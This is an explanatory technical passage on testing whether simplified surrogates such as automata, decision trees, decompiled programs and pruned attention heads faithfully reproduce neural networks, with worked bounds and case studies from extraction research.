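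This conclusion is much stronger than the 3/n bound because two low-degree polynomials that differ at all must differ on at least a fraction 1 − d/q of the inputs, not just on a few rare ones. A few random tests will therefore almost certainly reveal any difference.

*Mirage* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to check tensor programs, the calculations on large arrays of numbers that make up a neural network. Its optimiser searches for faster versions of these programs and compares each candidate with the original on random inputs from finite fields. Because the arithmetic uses whole numbers, rounding can't make equivalent programs appear different.

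The calculations also include exponentials, which are not polynomials. Mirage replaces the number e with a whole number whose powers repeat. Modulo 7, for instance, the powers of 2 repeat as 1, 2, 4, so only the remainder of the exponent after division by 3 matters. Mirage therefore computes exponents modulo one prime, q, and everything else modulo another, p. The rule that eˣ × eʸ = eˣ⁺ʸ still holds in this arithmetic. But the result of an exponential exists only modulo p and can't serve as an exponent, so the method allows at most one exponential on any path from input to output.

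Wu and colleagues prove that equivalent programs always pass, and that repeating the test enough times will expose programs that differ with any desired probability. Let k be the number of terms with different exponents in the difference between the programs. One test may miss the difference with probability of about 1 − 1/k, so reducing the chance of error to δ takes about k × ln(1/δ) tests. For k = 100 and a one-in-a-million chance of error, that is about 1,400 tests.

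In practice, Mirage runs a single test, with p = 227 and q = 113, which gives a weaker guarantee than the theory allows. The theorem also requires q to exceed d × k⁴, so with q = 113 it covers at most three terms. The test is still a good filter, and Wu and colleagues have seen no wrong program accepted. They plan to add a check with the full guarantee for the best program at the end of the search. The test also doesn't support ReLUs, and programs that are equal in exact arithmetic can still have the rounding differences described earlier.

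### Automata with a limited number of states

An automaton can read infinitely many strings, but if a tester knows a limit on its number of states, a finite set of strings is enough. Chow's W-method, published in 1978 and discovered independently by Vasilevskii, constructs such a set from three parts:

(a way to reach each state) + (every sequence of up to k + 1 inputs) + (inputs that tell the states apart).

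Here k is the number of extra states that the unknown machine may have beyond those of the known one.

A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it and produces no response. A push produces the response "blocked" if the turnstile is locked. If it is unlocked, a push produces "free" and locks it again. The tester reaches the locked state by doing nothing and the unlocked state by inserting a coin, and a push tells the two states apart. For k = 0, the middle part is nothing, a coin or a push. Combining the parts and dropping any sequence that is the beginning of another leaves three tests, each starting from a fresh machine.

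| Test | Correct responses | What the last push checks |
|---|---|---|
| push, push | blocked, blocked | A push leaves a locked turnstile locked |
| coin, coin, push | none, none, free | A second coin leaves it unlocked |
| coin, push, push | none, free, blocked | A push locks an unlocked turnstile |

Any machine with at most two states that passes these tests is equivalent to the turnstile. Such a machine blocks a push at the start and allows one after a coin, so it must have two states, and by assumption it has no others. The tests then show where each input leads from each state, which determines the response to every input sequence.

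A machine with three states can pass all three tests and still be wrong. Suppose two pushes in a row unlock its bar, so it blocks the first two pushes, as it should, but allows the third. The suite for k = 1 detects this fault because it includes three pushes in a row.

For this turnstile, the suite contains 3 × 2ᵏ tests. That is 6 for one extra state, 3,072 for ten and about 3.2 billion for thirty. More generally, according to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), the number of tests grows at most in proportion to

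(number of known states)² × (number of input symbols)ᵏ⁺¹.

A large known machine is therefore manageable, but uncertainty about the unknown machine is expensive.

Further assumptions can reduce the number of tests. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024), in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, give the example of a coffee machine with four inputs and up to two extra states. If two of the inputs never help to reach a new state, the middle part of each test can omit them, and the suite shrinks from 112 tests to 12. But Kruger and colleagues acknowledge that a tester who can't see inside the machine can't check this assumption.

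Vaandrager and Melse show that some existing test suites guarantee more than people had realised. They object that a small limit on extra states is rarely realistic, since adding one true-or-false variable to a program can double the number of states. They instead assume that every state of the unknown machine lies within k inputs of one the tester already knows how to reach. The W-method's suite is complete under this assumption too. With k = 10, the turnstile's 3,072 tests were originally guaranteed to expose any faulty machine with up to 12 states. They also expose faulty machines with as many as 3,071 states, as long as every state is within ten inputs of one reached by doing nothing or inserting a coin. A turnstile that opens after a secret sequence of twenty inputs could still pass every test.

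*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) extends the W-method to automata that can follow several paths at once, and to weighted automata, which assign a number to each string instead of accepting or rejecting it. The weights in its worked case are whole numbers, but a network's scores usually aren't.

### When a limit on test length exists

A cruder approach is to try every string up to some length. Chen, Ma and Li (2025) show in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* that, for two automata with at most c states each, reading strings of 0s and 1s, testing every string up to length 2c − 2 settles whether they are equivalent. For ten states, this means about 524,000 strings of up to 18 symbols. They also prove that, for any class of models a computer can run, a computable limit on length exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether two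 models in the class are equivalent.

Given a limit on test length, an algorithm can decide equivalence by trying every string up to that limit. Conversely, given an algorithm that decides equivalence, we can find the limit for models up to a certain size by listing all pairs of them, discarding the equivalent pairs and searching for the shortest string that separates each remaining pair. The limit is the length of the longest of these strings. Some classes have no algorithm that decides equivalence, including context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as those in programming languages.

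*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that C-RASP programs have no computable limit either, even with only two layers. The same is true of idealised transformers whose attention calculations become more precise as the input gets longer. Transformers with fixed precision do have a computable limit, but it grows exponentially with the size of the model, and in the worst case strings of that length are necessary. Testing every string up to that length is infeasible for all but tiny models.

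### Tests plus hypotheses

Gaudel and Le Gall (2008), in *Testing Data Types Implementations from Algebraic Specifications*, offer a general way to think about these cases. They start from an exhaustive test set, which contains every test that a specification implies and is usually infinite. They also make a minimal hypothesis about the program: it is deterministic, it produces only values that the specified operations can produce, and a tester can compare its results. Under that hypothesis,

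the program passes every exhaustive test ⇔ the program is correct.

A tester can replace the exhaustive test set with a finite one by adding stronger hypotheses. With a uniformity hypothesis, the tester divides the tests into groups and assumes that a program that passes one test in a group passes them all. With a regularity hypothesis, the tester assumes that a program that passes every test up to a certain size also passes the larger ones. If the hypotheses are true, passing the finite set proves that the program is correct.

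For a surrogate, the exhaustive test set contains every input in the domain, with the original's output as the expected answer. If someone tests one input per branch of a surrogate decision tree and claims that the tree matches the network everywhere, they are relying on a uniformity hypothesis. If they test strings of up to 150 characters and claim agreement at every length, they are relying on a regularity hypothesis. Regularity is usually a guess for a network, but it is a theorem for two automata with at most ten states each, since agreement on all strings up to length 18 guarantees agreement on longer strings.

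Stating the guess is still worthwhile because someone may be able to check it another way. Gaudel and Le Gall warn that the size limit in a regularity hypothesis often has to account for details in the code, such as the length of an array. If a program stores its input in an array with 256 places, tests of up to 150 characters will never show what happens when the array is full, but a person reading the code might notice the problem at once.

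### Which assumptions does a trained network meet?

Some networks have a domain small enough to enumerate, but most don't. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma doesn't apply to a ReLU network as a whole, because the network is not a polynomial. It is piecewise linear, though, and on each piece where both models are linear, d + 1 suitable tests settle whether they are equivalent, where d is the input dimension. For an image with 784 pixels, that would be 785 tests per piece.

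But there can be too many pieces to test. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* proves that even counting them is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer, so probably no fast method can always count them. A tester who sees only the outputs also doesn't know where one piece ends and the next begins.

Knowing the size of the network isn't enough to fix this. Suppose a tester compares two networks at every whole number from 0 to 100, and one of them contains the additional term

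10 × [max(0, x − 50.4) − 2 × max(0, x − 50.5) + max(0, x − 50.6)].

This term is zero everywhere except between 50.4 and 50.6, where it rises to 1 and falls back. It takes only three ReLUs, and all 101 tests miss it. A finer grid would catch this spike but miss a narrower one, which also takes three ReLUs. Limiting the number of units therefore doesn't provide a fixed test suite that settles equivalence, although limiting the number of states does for automata.

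A tester who chooses each input based on earlier outputs can do better. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an attack that reconstructs a functionally equivalent copy of a fully connected ReLU network from its outputs on chosen inputs. This is the best evidence that a finite number of queries can be enough for real networks. However, the attack relies on certain unlucky events not occurring. The attackers do not expect these events in practice, but a very narrow spike could well be one. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* constructs networks for which any such attack needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the network's width.

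Confirming that a copy is exact is also hard. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) calls it simple to check that two networks nearly match on all but a billionth of inputs, but infeasible to compute directly whether they do so on every input. Matching up the parameters failed for some copies that passed the easier check, so it could not provide a proof for them. Other methods worked only for small networks.

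Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and update a list of internal numbers. The limit on how many states they can have is far too large for the W-method to be useful. With 100 internal numbers of 32 bits each, a network has at most 2³²⁰⁰ states. In exact arithmetic there may be no limit. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves that no algorithm can always decide whether a recurrent ReLU language model is equivalent to a given probabilistic automaton.

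### Surrogates built to meet an assumption

The assumption has to hold for the original model as well as the surrogate. A builder can choose a surrogate that satisfies it, such as an automaton with ten states or a linear formula, but the original may still be almost any function. When the W-method is used to compare an automaton with a network, the network is the unknown machine, so the limit on extra states has to hold for the network. Similarly, if a linear surrogate matches a network at d + 1 points, the tests show that no other linear function would fit those points, but they don't show that the network is linear.

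When someone compares two surrogates, the assumption does hold for both. A builder might extract a 50-state automaton from a network and then reduce it to ten states by hand. The W-method can settle whether the two automata are equivalent, because both state counts are known, but not whether either matches the network.

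## How have surrogates extracted from networks fared when tested?

People therefore usually have to run both an extracted surrogate and its network to find out whether they match. Researchers have done this for surrogates of increasing expressive power, from weighted sums to whole programs. Many scored well, but the scores depended heavily on which inputs the researchers tested and what they counted as a match.

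### Linear models and trees

Eshbaugh tested the simplest kind of surrogate. For each dataset, Eshbaugh trained a neural network, fitted one linear model to the data, and fitted a second linear model, the surrogate, to the network's predictions. The fidelity score, the R² mentioned earlier, is

1 − (average squared gap between network and surrogate) / (variance of the network's output),

which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a surrogate no better than a constant. On an artificial task where the answer follows the curve x × sin(x), the network learned the curve almost perfectly and the surrogate scored about zero. That is the right result, since no straight line comes close to this curve.

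The result on the medical-insurance data was less encouraging. The surrogate had a fidelity of 0.92 but explained only 67% of the variation in actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for the linear model fitted directly to the data. The network's advantage over the linear model was therefore 9 percentage points, and a surrogate with a fidelity of 0.92 can lose nearly all of that because it leaves out 8% of the variation in the network's output.

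The fidelity score constrains the surrogate's accuracy only loosely here. Typical errors are proportional to the square roots of the unexplained shares of variation, √0.13 ≈ 0.36 for the network against the real costs and √0.08 ≈ 0.28 for the surrogate against the network. These errors add up to 0.64 if they always point the same way and nearly cancel if they always point opposite ways. The surrogate could therefore explain anywhere from about 59% to 99% of the variation in costs (assuming the network's predictions vary about as much as the costs do). Eshbaugh's surrogate was near the bottom of that range.

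Eshbaugh also trained a network on Californian house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income distribution, and tested it on the two ends.

| Homes | Fidelity of surrogate | Network's typical error | Surrogate's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% by income | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Among the richest homes, the surrogate matched the network as well as it did among homes in the middle of the range. The network predicted prices much less accurately for the richest homes, and the surrogate happened to have smaller errors there.

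Craven and Shavlik were extracting decision trees from trained networks by 1995. Decision trees can follow curves and thresholds that a weighted sum can't. Their TREPAN algorithm needs the extra examples mentioned earlier because each yes-or-no question splits the data, and after ten questions a set of 1,000 examples has only about one left per branch.

The rate at which a tree agrees with a network can be a misleading measure of fidelity when one class is rare. Suppose a network flags 10 patients out of 1,000 as high-risk. A tree that flags nobody is useless, but it agrees with the network on 99% of patients. A tree that flags eight of the ten patients and two others agrees on 99.6%. The 2017 paper *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* scored its extracted trees by F1, which gives the first tree zero and the second 0.8.

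### The L* loop

A tree or a weighted sum takes a fixed list of inputs, whereas an automaton reads strings of any length. A common way to extract an automaton is L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* needs a teacher to answer two kinds of query. For a membership query, the teacher says whether a given string should be accepted. For an equivalence query, the teacher either confirms that a proposed automaton is correct or supplies a counterexample. In extraction, the network serves as the teacher.

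Suppose a network reads strings made up of the letter a, and accepts those whose length is a multiple of three.

1. L* runs the network on the empty string, "a" and "aa". The network accepts the empty string and rejects the other two.
2. Since "a" and "aa" look alike so far, L* proposes an automaton with two states that accepts the empty string and rejects everything else.
3. A comparison on sampled strings turns up "aaa", which the network accepts and the automaton rejects.
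4. One more a leads to acceptance after "aa" but not after "a", so these two strings can't lead to the same state. L* separates them, runs a few more strings to work out where each letter leads, and proposes an automaton with three states. This one is correct.

If the network behaves like an automaton with finitely many states, and every equivalence query gets a correct answer, the loop ends with an exact copy. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network on a string. The equivalence queries are the weak point, because answering one correctly means solving the problem that differential testing was meant to avoid.

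The usual substitute is a random sample. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, draw

n = (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i × ln 2)

inputs for the i-th equivalence query, and accept the automaton if none of them shows a disagreement. This is the zero-disagreement bound from earlier with an allowance for repeated attempts. The i-th query may wrongly accept a bad automaton with probability at most δ/2ⁱ, and these probabilities add up to no more than δ however many queries there are. With ε and δ both set to 0.005, the first query takes about 1,200 tests and the tenth about 2,450. At that price, there is at most a 0.5% chance that the loop ever accepts an automaton that disagrees with the network on more than 0.5% of inputs from the test distribution.

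### Automata that exposed the network's mistakes

Random sampling finds counterexamples slowly once the automaton and the network nearly agree. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, instead used the network's internal values to find them. They divided the possible values of a recurrent network's hidden vector into regions and treated each region as a state of a second, rougher automaton, which is easy to compare with the first.

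When the two automata disagree, at least one of them is wrong about the network. Suppose the rough automaton puts "a" and "aa" in the same region, while the one from L* keeps them apart because adding another "a" to each has different effects. The method runs the resulting strings, "aa" and "aaa", through the network. If the network's outputs match the L* automaton's predictions, the region is too coarse and the method splits it. If not, one of the strings is a counterexample for L*. Every counterexample is therefore a string on which the network and the L* automaton disagree, and every state in the final automaton is needed to match the network's behavior on some actual input.

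Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that the search can end with the two automata in agreement while the network still differs from both. For some networks, the search didn't end in reasonable time, and the automaton grew past 30,000 states. They then set a limit and kept the last automaton L* had proposed, which in their experience still matched the network well.

Some networks that had scored 100% on both their training and test sets for simple languages had still not learned those languages. Extracting automata from the networks revealed this by producing strings that the networks got wrong and that were in neither set.

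This works because L* always proposes the smallest automaton that fits the data so far, and for a simple task that automaton will often recognize exactly the intended language. Any further counterexample is then a string that the network misclassifies. Suppose the network in the earlier example also wrongly accepts the string of exactly 20 a's. L* first proposes the correct three-state automaton, and if the search then finds that string, the disagreement reveals the network's error.

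This discovery is inconvenient for someone who wants a faithful surrogate, because an automaton that copies this one mistake has to count up to 20 and so needs 24 states instead of three. Weiss and colleagues similarly found that long counterexamples often made the automaton much larger without making it match the network better elsewhere, so they always gave L* the shortest counterexample available.

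Researchers have since tried other ways to build the automaton. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) treats each list of internal numbers that a recurrent network reaches as a state. If two strings produce identical lists, the network will process any later symbols in the same way, so the strings can be merged without error. Merging strings whose lists are only close may introduce errors, because later symbols can increase the difference. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, extract automata from networks whose input symbols are lists of decimal numbers, so the alphabet may be infinite. They compare their algorithm with earlier ones on the Tomita grammars, a standard set of seven small languages of 0s and 1s (one consists of the strings without three 0s in a row).

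### Brackets that don't match

Da Silva and Yovine extract grammars that can check brackets nested to any depth. No automaton with a fixed number of states can do this, because it would have to track an unlimited number of open brackets. An earlier method for extracting such grammars looked for counterexamples by searching a recurrent network's internal state. Da Silva and Yovine use random samples instead, so their method works on any model that accepts or rejects strings, including transformers.

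The earlier method also ran the network only on strings with matching brackets and assumed the network would reject all others. Da Silva and Yovine tried this on a transformer that another researcher had trained to recognise balanced brackets of one type. The extracted grammar had two rules and described balanced brackets exactly. When they let the algorithm run the transformer on unbalanced strings too, the transformer accepted 9,535 of 12,001, of which 4,464 had too many closing brackets and 5,071 had too many opening ones. The grammar rejects all of these strings.

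The perfect result on balanced strings was almost worthless as evidence. With one type of bracket and no other symbols, every well-formed string belongs to the language, so the right answer is always "accept". A network that accepted everything would have produced the same grammar. Da Silva and Yovine built an artificial model that accepts every string over an alphabet with one extra symbol, and the earlier method extracted a three-rule grammar from it.

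The transformer accepted 79% of the unbalanced strings it was run on, but this figure does not estimate p, because the algorithm chose strings as it went along, partly in response to earlier acceptances. Still, a single accepted unbalanced string is enough to refute the claim that the transformer follows the grammar on all strings. The surrogate was faithful on the domain where the two were compared, but a reader who saw only the two-rule grammar would naturally assume it was faithful on a much larger one.

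### Programs decompiled from transformers

Programs can express more than any of these, and Huang and colleagues have made the most thorough recent attempt to extract programs from ordinary transformers. Assuming linear layer normalisation, they translate the network exactly into a D-RASP program and then prune the program, in one case from 16,201,616 lines to three.

They began by pruning whole connections between the network's components, which removed many lines at a time without ever writing out all 16 million. They then split the surviving connections into separate routes. Each connection had an adjustable gate that, when closed, replaced the signal with a constant tuned to do as little damage as possible. The procedure adjusted all the gates together to minimise the same kind of sum as before, unfaithfulness plus λ times complexity, where complexity was the number of connections kept.

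The team tried many values of λ to get a series of programs for each network, ranging from long ones that matched it closely to short ones that matched it roughly. They then kept the shortest program that matched the network on at least 90% of test strings.

A program matches the network on a string only if it chooses the same symbol at every scored position, which is a strict test for tasks with long answers. A program that agreed with the network at 99.9% of positions, with the exceptions scattered at random, would match on only about 90% of strings with 100 scored positions. For a task with a one-symbol answer, such as naming the most frequent character, a program would reach the same match rate by agreeing with the network on nine answers out of ten.

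Decompilation worked for all eight algorithmic tasks on which some network had learned to handle strings longer than those in its training data. For formal languages, nine of the 14 networks that had learned this yielded a program. The four-line program for brackets nested at most four deep, for example, computes the share of each kind of bracket so far and uses these shares to determine which symbols may come next. An opening bracket is allowed while fewer than four are open, a closing bracket is allowed while at least one is open, and the string may end when it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.

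The five failures are surprising because these languages look just as easy. One has at most three levels of nesting, and another consists of the string "abab" repeated any number of times. All five networks gave perfect answers at every length tested, but their layer normalisation mattered too much for a linear version to replace it. This method can therefore fail to find a simple surrogate even when a network solves a simple task perfectly.

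Results also varied when networks were retrained on the same task. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting points for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, and 56 of the 80 could be decompiled. All ten sorting networks could be decompiled, but only one of the ten networks for a counting task could. The other nine had not learned to handle longer strings.

### What the other 10% may hide

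Huang and colleagues say they chose the 90% threshold "based on common sense". The finished programs exceeded it, matching their networks on 95% of test strings on average. The remaining strings still matter, because an average doesn't show where the programs and networks disagree.

The strings on which a program and the network disagree could all be of one kind. For most tasks, the team chose string lengths evenly up to 150, so a program could differ from the network on every string of up to 15 characters, match it on all longer ones, and still pass. It could also get every tie wrong, if ties made up less than a tenth of the sample.

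The disagreements could also include every mistake the network makes. Each of the 22 successfully decompiled networks in the main results gave fully correct answers on at least 97% of strings, averaged over the three length ranges tested. A program written by hand to solve the task perfectly, without examining any network, would therefore have matched each of them on about 97% of strings or more, which is a higher rate than the extracted programs achieved on average.

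So the match rate can't show that an extracted program captures anything about a network beyond the task it learned. The stronger argument for these programs is that the team made them by deleting parts of the network's own calculation rather than by fitting a program to the task. That is evidence about how the network works inside, which has to be tested differently.

The choice of test inputs also affected the results. Six networks were nearly perfect on strings of up to 50 symbols but failed on the longest ones. Huang and colleagues couldn't decompile any of the six when they compared outputs on strings of up to 150 symbols. When they compared only strings of up to 50, they found matching programs for three of the networks, while the programs for the other three still hardly matched. They point out that a program obtained this way can't explain why the network fails on longer strings,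 since it doesn't match the network there.

For the formal languages, the team ran the networks only on valid strings, much as the earlier grammar-extraction method did. Their comparison is stricter, though, because the network has to mark every symbol that may come next at each position. The tests therefore show whether the program and the network forbid the same symbols, but not what either model would do after a forbidden symbol.

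### An audit of Transformer Programs

Transformer Programs are transformers restricted from the start so that they can be turned into readable code. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* tests them on nine small tasks. It compares their outputs with the correct answers, not with a network's outputs, so it measures accuracy rather than faithfulness. But it is unusually informative about how many errors a sampled test can miss, and such a test can miss disagreements between two models in the same way.

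One program labels each symbol in a string with the number of times it occurs, so that 1, 5, 1, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1. It got every string in its sampled test set right, but given seven copies of the symbol 4, it returns six at every position. Its code counts to seven correctly but then picks the answer from a list of labels that stops at six, because no training example had needed a seven.

Other programs had faults of the same general kind.

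| Program | Fully correct answers on sampled tests | A failure found later |
|---|---|---|
| Counting occurrences | 100% | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4: answers 6 throughout |
| Sorting | 100% | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 becomes 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Reversing | 99.79% | 3, 1, 3 becomes 3, 3, 3 |
| Addition, after improved training | 76.30% | 19 + 22 gives 31 |

The researchers also trained a second counting model with the same configuration and ran it on its entire domain, the 335,922 strings of one to seven symbols from an alphabet of six. It failed on 42 strings: all six strings of seven identical symbols, and 36 of the 216 strings in which some symbol occurs exactly six times. The label six was available to this model, so a missing label can't explain those 36 failures.

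A failure rate of 42 in 335,922 is about one in 8,000. The chance that 1,000 strings drawn uniformly from the domain would miss all 42 is

(1 − 42/335,922)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 88%.

A tester would need about 24,000 draws for a 95% chance of finding at least one string on which the surrogate and the network disagree. Testing all 335,922 strings takes only 14 times as many tests and shows whether the two agree on the whole domain.

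These figures also depend on how the tester draws the strings. If every string in the domain is equally likely, a string of seven identical symbols comes up about once in 56,000 tests. If the tester first picks a length from one to seven and then fills in the symbols at random, it comes up about once in 327,000. Both are reasonable ways to generate "random strings of up to seven symbols", and a reader can't tell which was used from a report that gives only the number of tests.

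Knowing about the failures helped the researchers repair the counting model. They added training examples with large counts and retrained it from five random starting points, and all five new models were right on every string in the domain. The sorting model was harder to repair. Five ordinarily trained models each failed on 4 to 20 of the 19,530 possible inputs. Adding examples with many repeated values fixed the failures on strings of six identical values but raised the average number of failures from 11 to about 48. After about 30 exploratory runs with different mixtures of examples, the researchers had one sorting model with no failures.

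### A program that lost its network's ability

The audit does provide some evidence about faithfulness in one case, when the program is extracted before training ends. During training, a Transformer Program is still an ordinary network that can blend options, for instance by taking 60% of one variable and 40% of another, whereas the extracted code must use only one. Training gradually pushes the network towards using a single option, but until training ends, the extracted program may behave quite differently from the network.

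The researchers saved an addition network at its highest score, when 90.50% of its answers were fully correct. The program extracted from it got 14.16% of 5,000 sums right. The network had to fill in every scored position correctly, including unused ones after the answer, while the program only had to get the answer's digits right. The program's test was easier, so the difference in scoring can't explain the drop.

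If both scores hold for the same kind of sums, the network was right and the program wrong on at least 90.50% − 14.16%, or about 76%, of them. The accuracy gap is therefore evidence about faithfulness, because two models whose accuracy differs this much can't agree often. When training instead ran to the end, so that the network had to make nearly all its choices discrete, the network's own score fell to 56.12%.

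## Does agreement on sampled inputs carry over to unusual or hostile ones?

The addition program and its network differed so often that almost any test would have revealed a disagreement. A surrogate that fails on only one kind of input is harder to detect. Suppose a surrogate of an image classifier disagrees with it on every X-ray, and X-rays make up one in 10,000 of the test images. The disagreement probability p is then 0.01%, and 3,000 random tests have a 74% chance of showing no disagreement. But if a hospital used the classifier only on X-rays, the surrogate would disagree with it on every image.

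### How far a bound carries over

Let p be the disagreement probability under the test distribution D, and p′ the disagreement probability under a new distribution D′. Suppose no input is more than r times as likely under D′ as under D. Each input on which the models disagree then adds at most r times as much to p′ as it adds to p, so

p′ ≤ r × p.

If 3,000 tests without a disagreement put p below 0.1%, and no input is more than five times as likely in the new use as in the tests, then p′ is below 0.5%. In the hospital, each X-ray is 10,000 times as likely as it was in the tests. With p at 0.01%, the bound on p′ is 10,000 × 0.01% = 100%, which is also the actual rate. To show that p′ is below 1% there, the tester would need about 3 million tests from the old distribution, enough to put p below one in a million. About 300 tests on the hospital's own X-rays would show the same thing.

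The ratio r can be large even when the change looks small. Suppose the test strings have 100 characters, each equally likely to be a or b, while in real use 55% of the characters are a. The string of 100 a's is then 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, times as likely in use as in testing. The true p′ is probably far below the resulting bound, because such strings are still extremely rare. But the bound has to hold even if the disagreements fall on exactly the strings that have become more common.

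If D′ can produce an input that D never produces, r is infinite and the formula gives no limit on p′. A tester can still limit p′ if such inputs are rare. For example, if 98% of the new inputs follow D and the other 2% come from elsewhere, p′ is at most 0.98p + 2%. But an attacker who finds one input on which the surrogate and the system disagree can send it every time, so a bound on p does not limit p′ in that case.

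### Simplified transformers on unfamiliar inputs

These formulas give the worst case. To see how real surrogates behave, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers on strings of correctly nested brackets, known as Dyck languages, with 20 bracket types and nesting up to ten deep. The networks had to predict closing brackets whose matching opening brackets were at least ten positions back.

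The team studied the second of the two layers, where a single attention head finds the most recent bracket that is still open. It does this by comparing lists of 32 numbers, one list for each position. The team simplified the head in three separate ways:

- They kept only the few directions in which the lists vary most, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition.
- They sorted the lists into clusters and replaced each list with the centre of its cluster.
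- They made the head attend only to its top-scoring position instead of spreading its attention over several ("one-hot attention").

They fitted the directions and clusters to 1,000 training sequences. One-hot attention needs no data.

| Test sequences | Original's accuracy | Surrogate with few directions | Surrogate with one-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar bracket patterns | Perfect | Nearly always matches | Faithful |
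| New bracket patterns | Almost perfect | Matches much less often | Faithful |
| Nesting of up to 20 levels | About 75% | Matches less often | Slightly more accurate than the original |

A surrogate that kept four of the 32 directions matched the original almost perfectly on familiar patterns. On new patterns, the original still worked but the surrogate often did not, so anyone relying on the surrogate would have predicted failures that never happened. Clustering had the same weakness.

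To match a bracket, the head has to find one at the right depth. Its vectors strongly encode whether a depth is odd or even. The simplified heads tended to keep that information but blur the exact depth, so they often picked a bracket an even number of positions away from the right one. A surrogate with eight directions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, just beyond the training data, where the original model still performed adequately.

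The surrogate with one-hot attention was wrong in the opposite direction, since it would make the network look more reliable than it is. On deeply nested sequences, the network sometimes gave its top score to the right bracket but also attended to others, which made its answer wrong. In these cases the surrogate attended only to the top-scoring bracket and answered correctly. It had been faithful on the new patterns, so passing one test on unfamiliar inputs doesn't guarantee passing another.

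The team then trained larger transformers to predict the next character in Java functions, and simplified one attention head at a time. The surrogates matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for tasks that need one precise piece of information, such as repeating a name used earlier. When the team simplified one head that appears to copy earlier words, the match on repeated words fell to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

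But there was no clear gap on Java functions nested more deeply than those in training, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. There was also no clear gap on one of two tests in which a transformer turned commands such as "turn thrice" into actions. Unfamiliar inputs don't always make a surrogate less faithful, and it is hard to tell in advance which ones will.

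### Features that carry little variance

One explanation Friedman and colleagues consider is that a simplification keeps whatever varies most inside the network, which may not be what matters most. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, demonstrate this with a network that reads 32 zeros and ones and gives two answers. The easy answer copies one input, and the hard one is whether the sum of four others is odd or even.

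The network learned to give both answers perfectly. But a plot of the two directions in which its last hidden layer varied most showed two clusters that corresponded to the easy answer and almost nothing that corresponded to the hard one. Teaching the network the hard answer first reduced this difference but didn't remove it. The same bias appeared in many other networks, although some combinations of design and task weakened or reversed it.

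Variance makes this worse because it grows with the square of a difference. Suppose one feature moves the internal values by 10 units and an equally common one moves them by 1 unit in another direction. The larger feature accounts for 100/101, or 99%, of the variance. A surrogate can therefore keep 99% of the variance and lose the smaller feature.

An ordinary test would expose this loss immediately in Lampinen and colleagues' network, because the hard answer is needed for every input and a surrogate without it could only guess. The danger is losing a weak feature that matters only for inputs that are rare in the tests. Friedman and colleagues mention a possible parallel in earlier work by Hooker and others, where pruning image classifiers mainly hurt performance on certain images, which people also tended to find hard.

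These networks were small, and larger models may behave differently, but researchers have the same concern about them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, lists the fidelity of such stand-ins among the field's open problems, especially the fidelity of sparse autoencoders, networks that researchers use to break a language model's internal values into more readable features.

*Position* (2026) recommends testing an explanation on inputs where the proposed mechanism should still work but likely shortcuts fail. For example, if a program is supposed to show that a network counts characters, the tester could use strings that end in a rare character. These strings would expose a network that merely repeats the last character.

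### Searching for disagreements

Random tests rarely reach a small group of inputs, so a tester may do better to search for disagreements deliberately. The mutation that NEZHA uses on ordinary programs also works on neural networks, where the tester can guide the search further with the network's gradient, which shows how a small change in each input value would change the scores.

A compiled copy whose scores stay very close to the original's can pick a different label only where the original's top two scores nearly tie. Few photographs produce such a near-tie, but the tester can use the original's gradient to alter any photograph towards one, then check whether the copy picks the other label. If a surrogate's parameters are also available, its gradient can help find inputs on which the two models disagree.

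DeepXplore (2017) and DiffChaser (2019) were early tools for finding disagreements between networks. Some tools also use coverage, favouring inputs that activate units no earlier test has activated. This makes the tests more varied, but coverage guarantees little, as the Cedar team found with line coverage.

*Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) describes PrecisionDiff, a tool that compares two copies of a language model running at different numerical precisions. It repeatedly changes some of a prompt's tokens, using gradients from both copies to find places where rounding is most likely to matter. After each change, it checks whether the copies behave alike. If they don't, it tries to locate the part of the model where the difference arises.

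An SMT solver can also search for disagreements, but only in small models or narrow domains.

A tester comparing language models may not know which differences to look for. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) groups words by context and looks for groups that one model predicts better than another. It found differences in contexts as specific as "were" in the phrase "if you were" and exclamation marks after emotional statements. A single average over all text would hide such differences.

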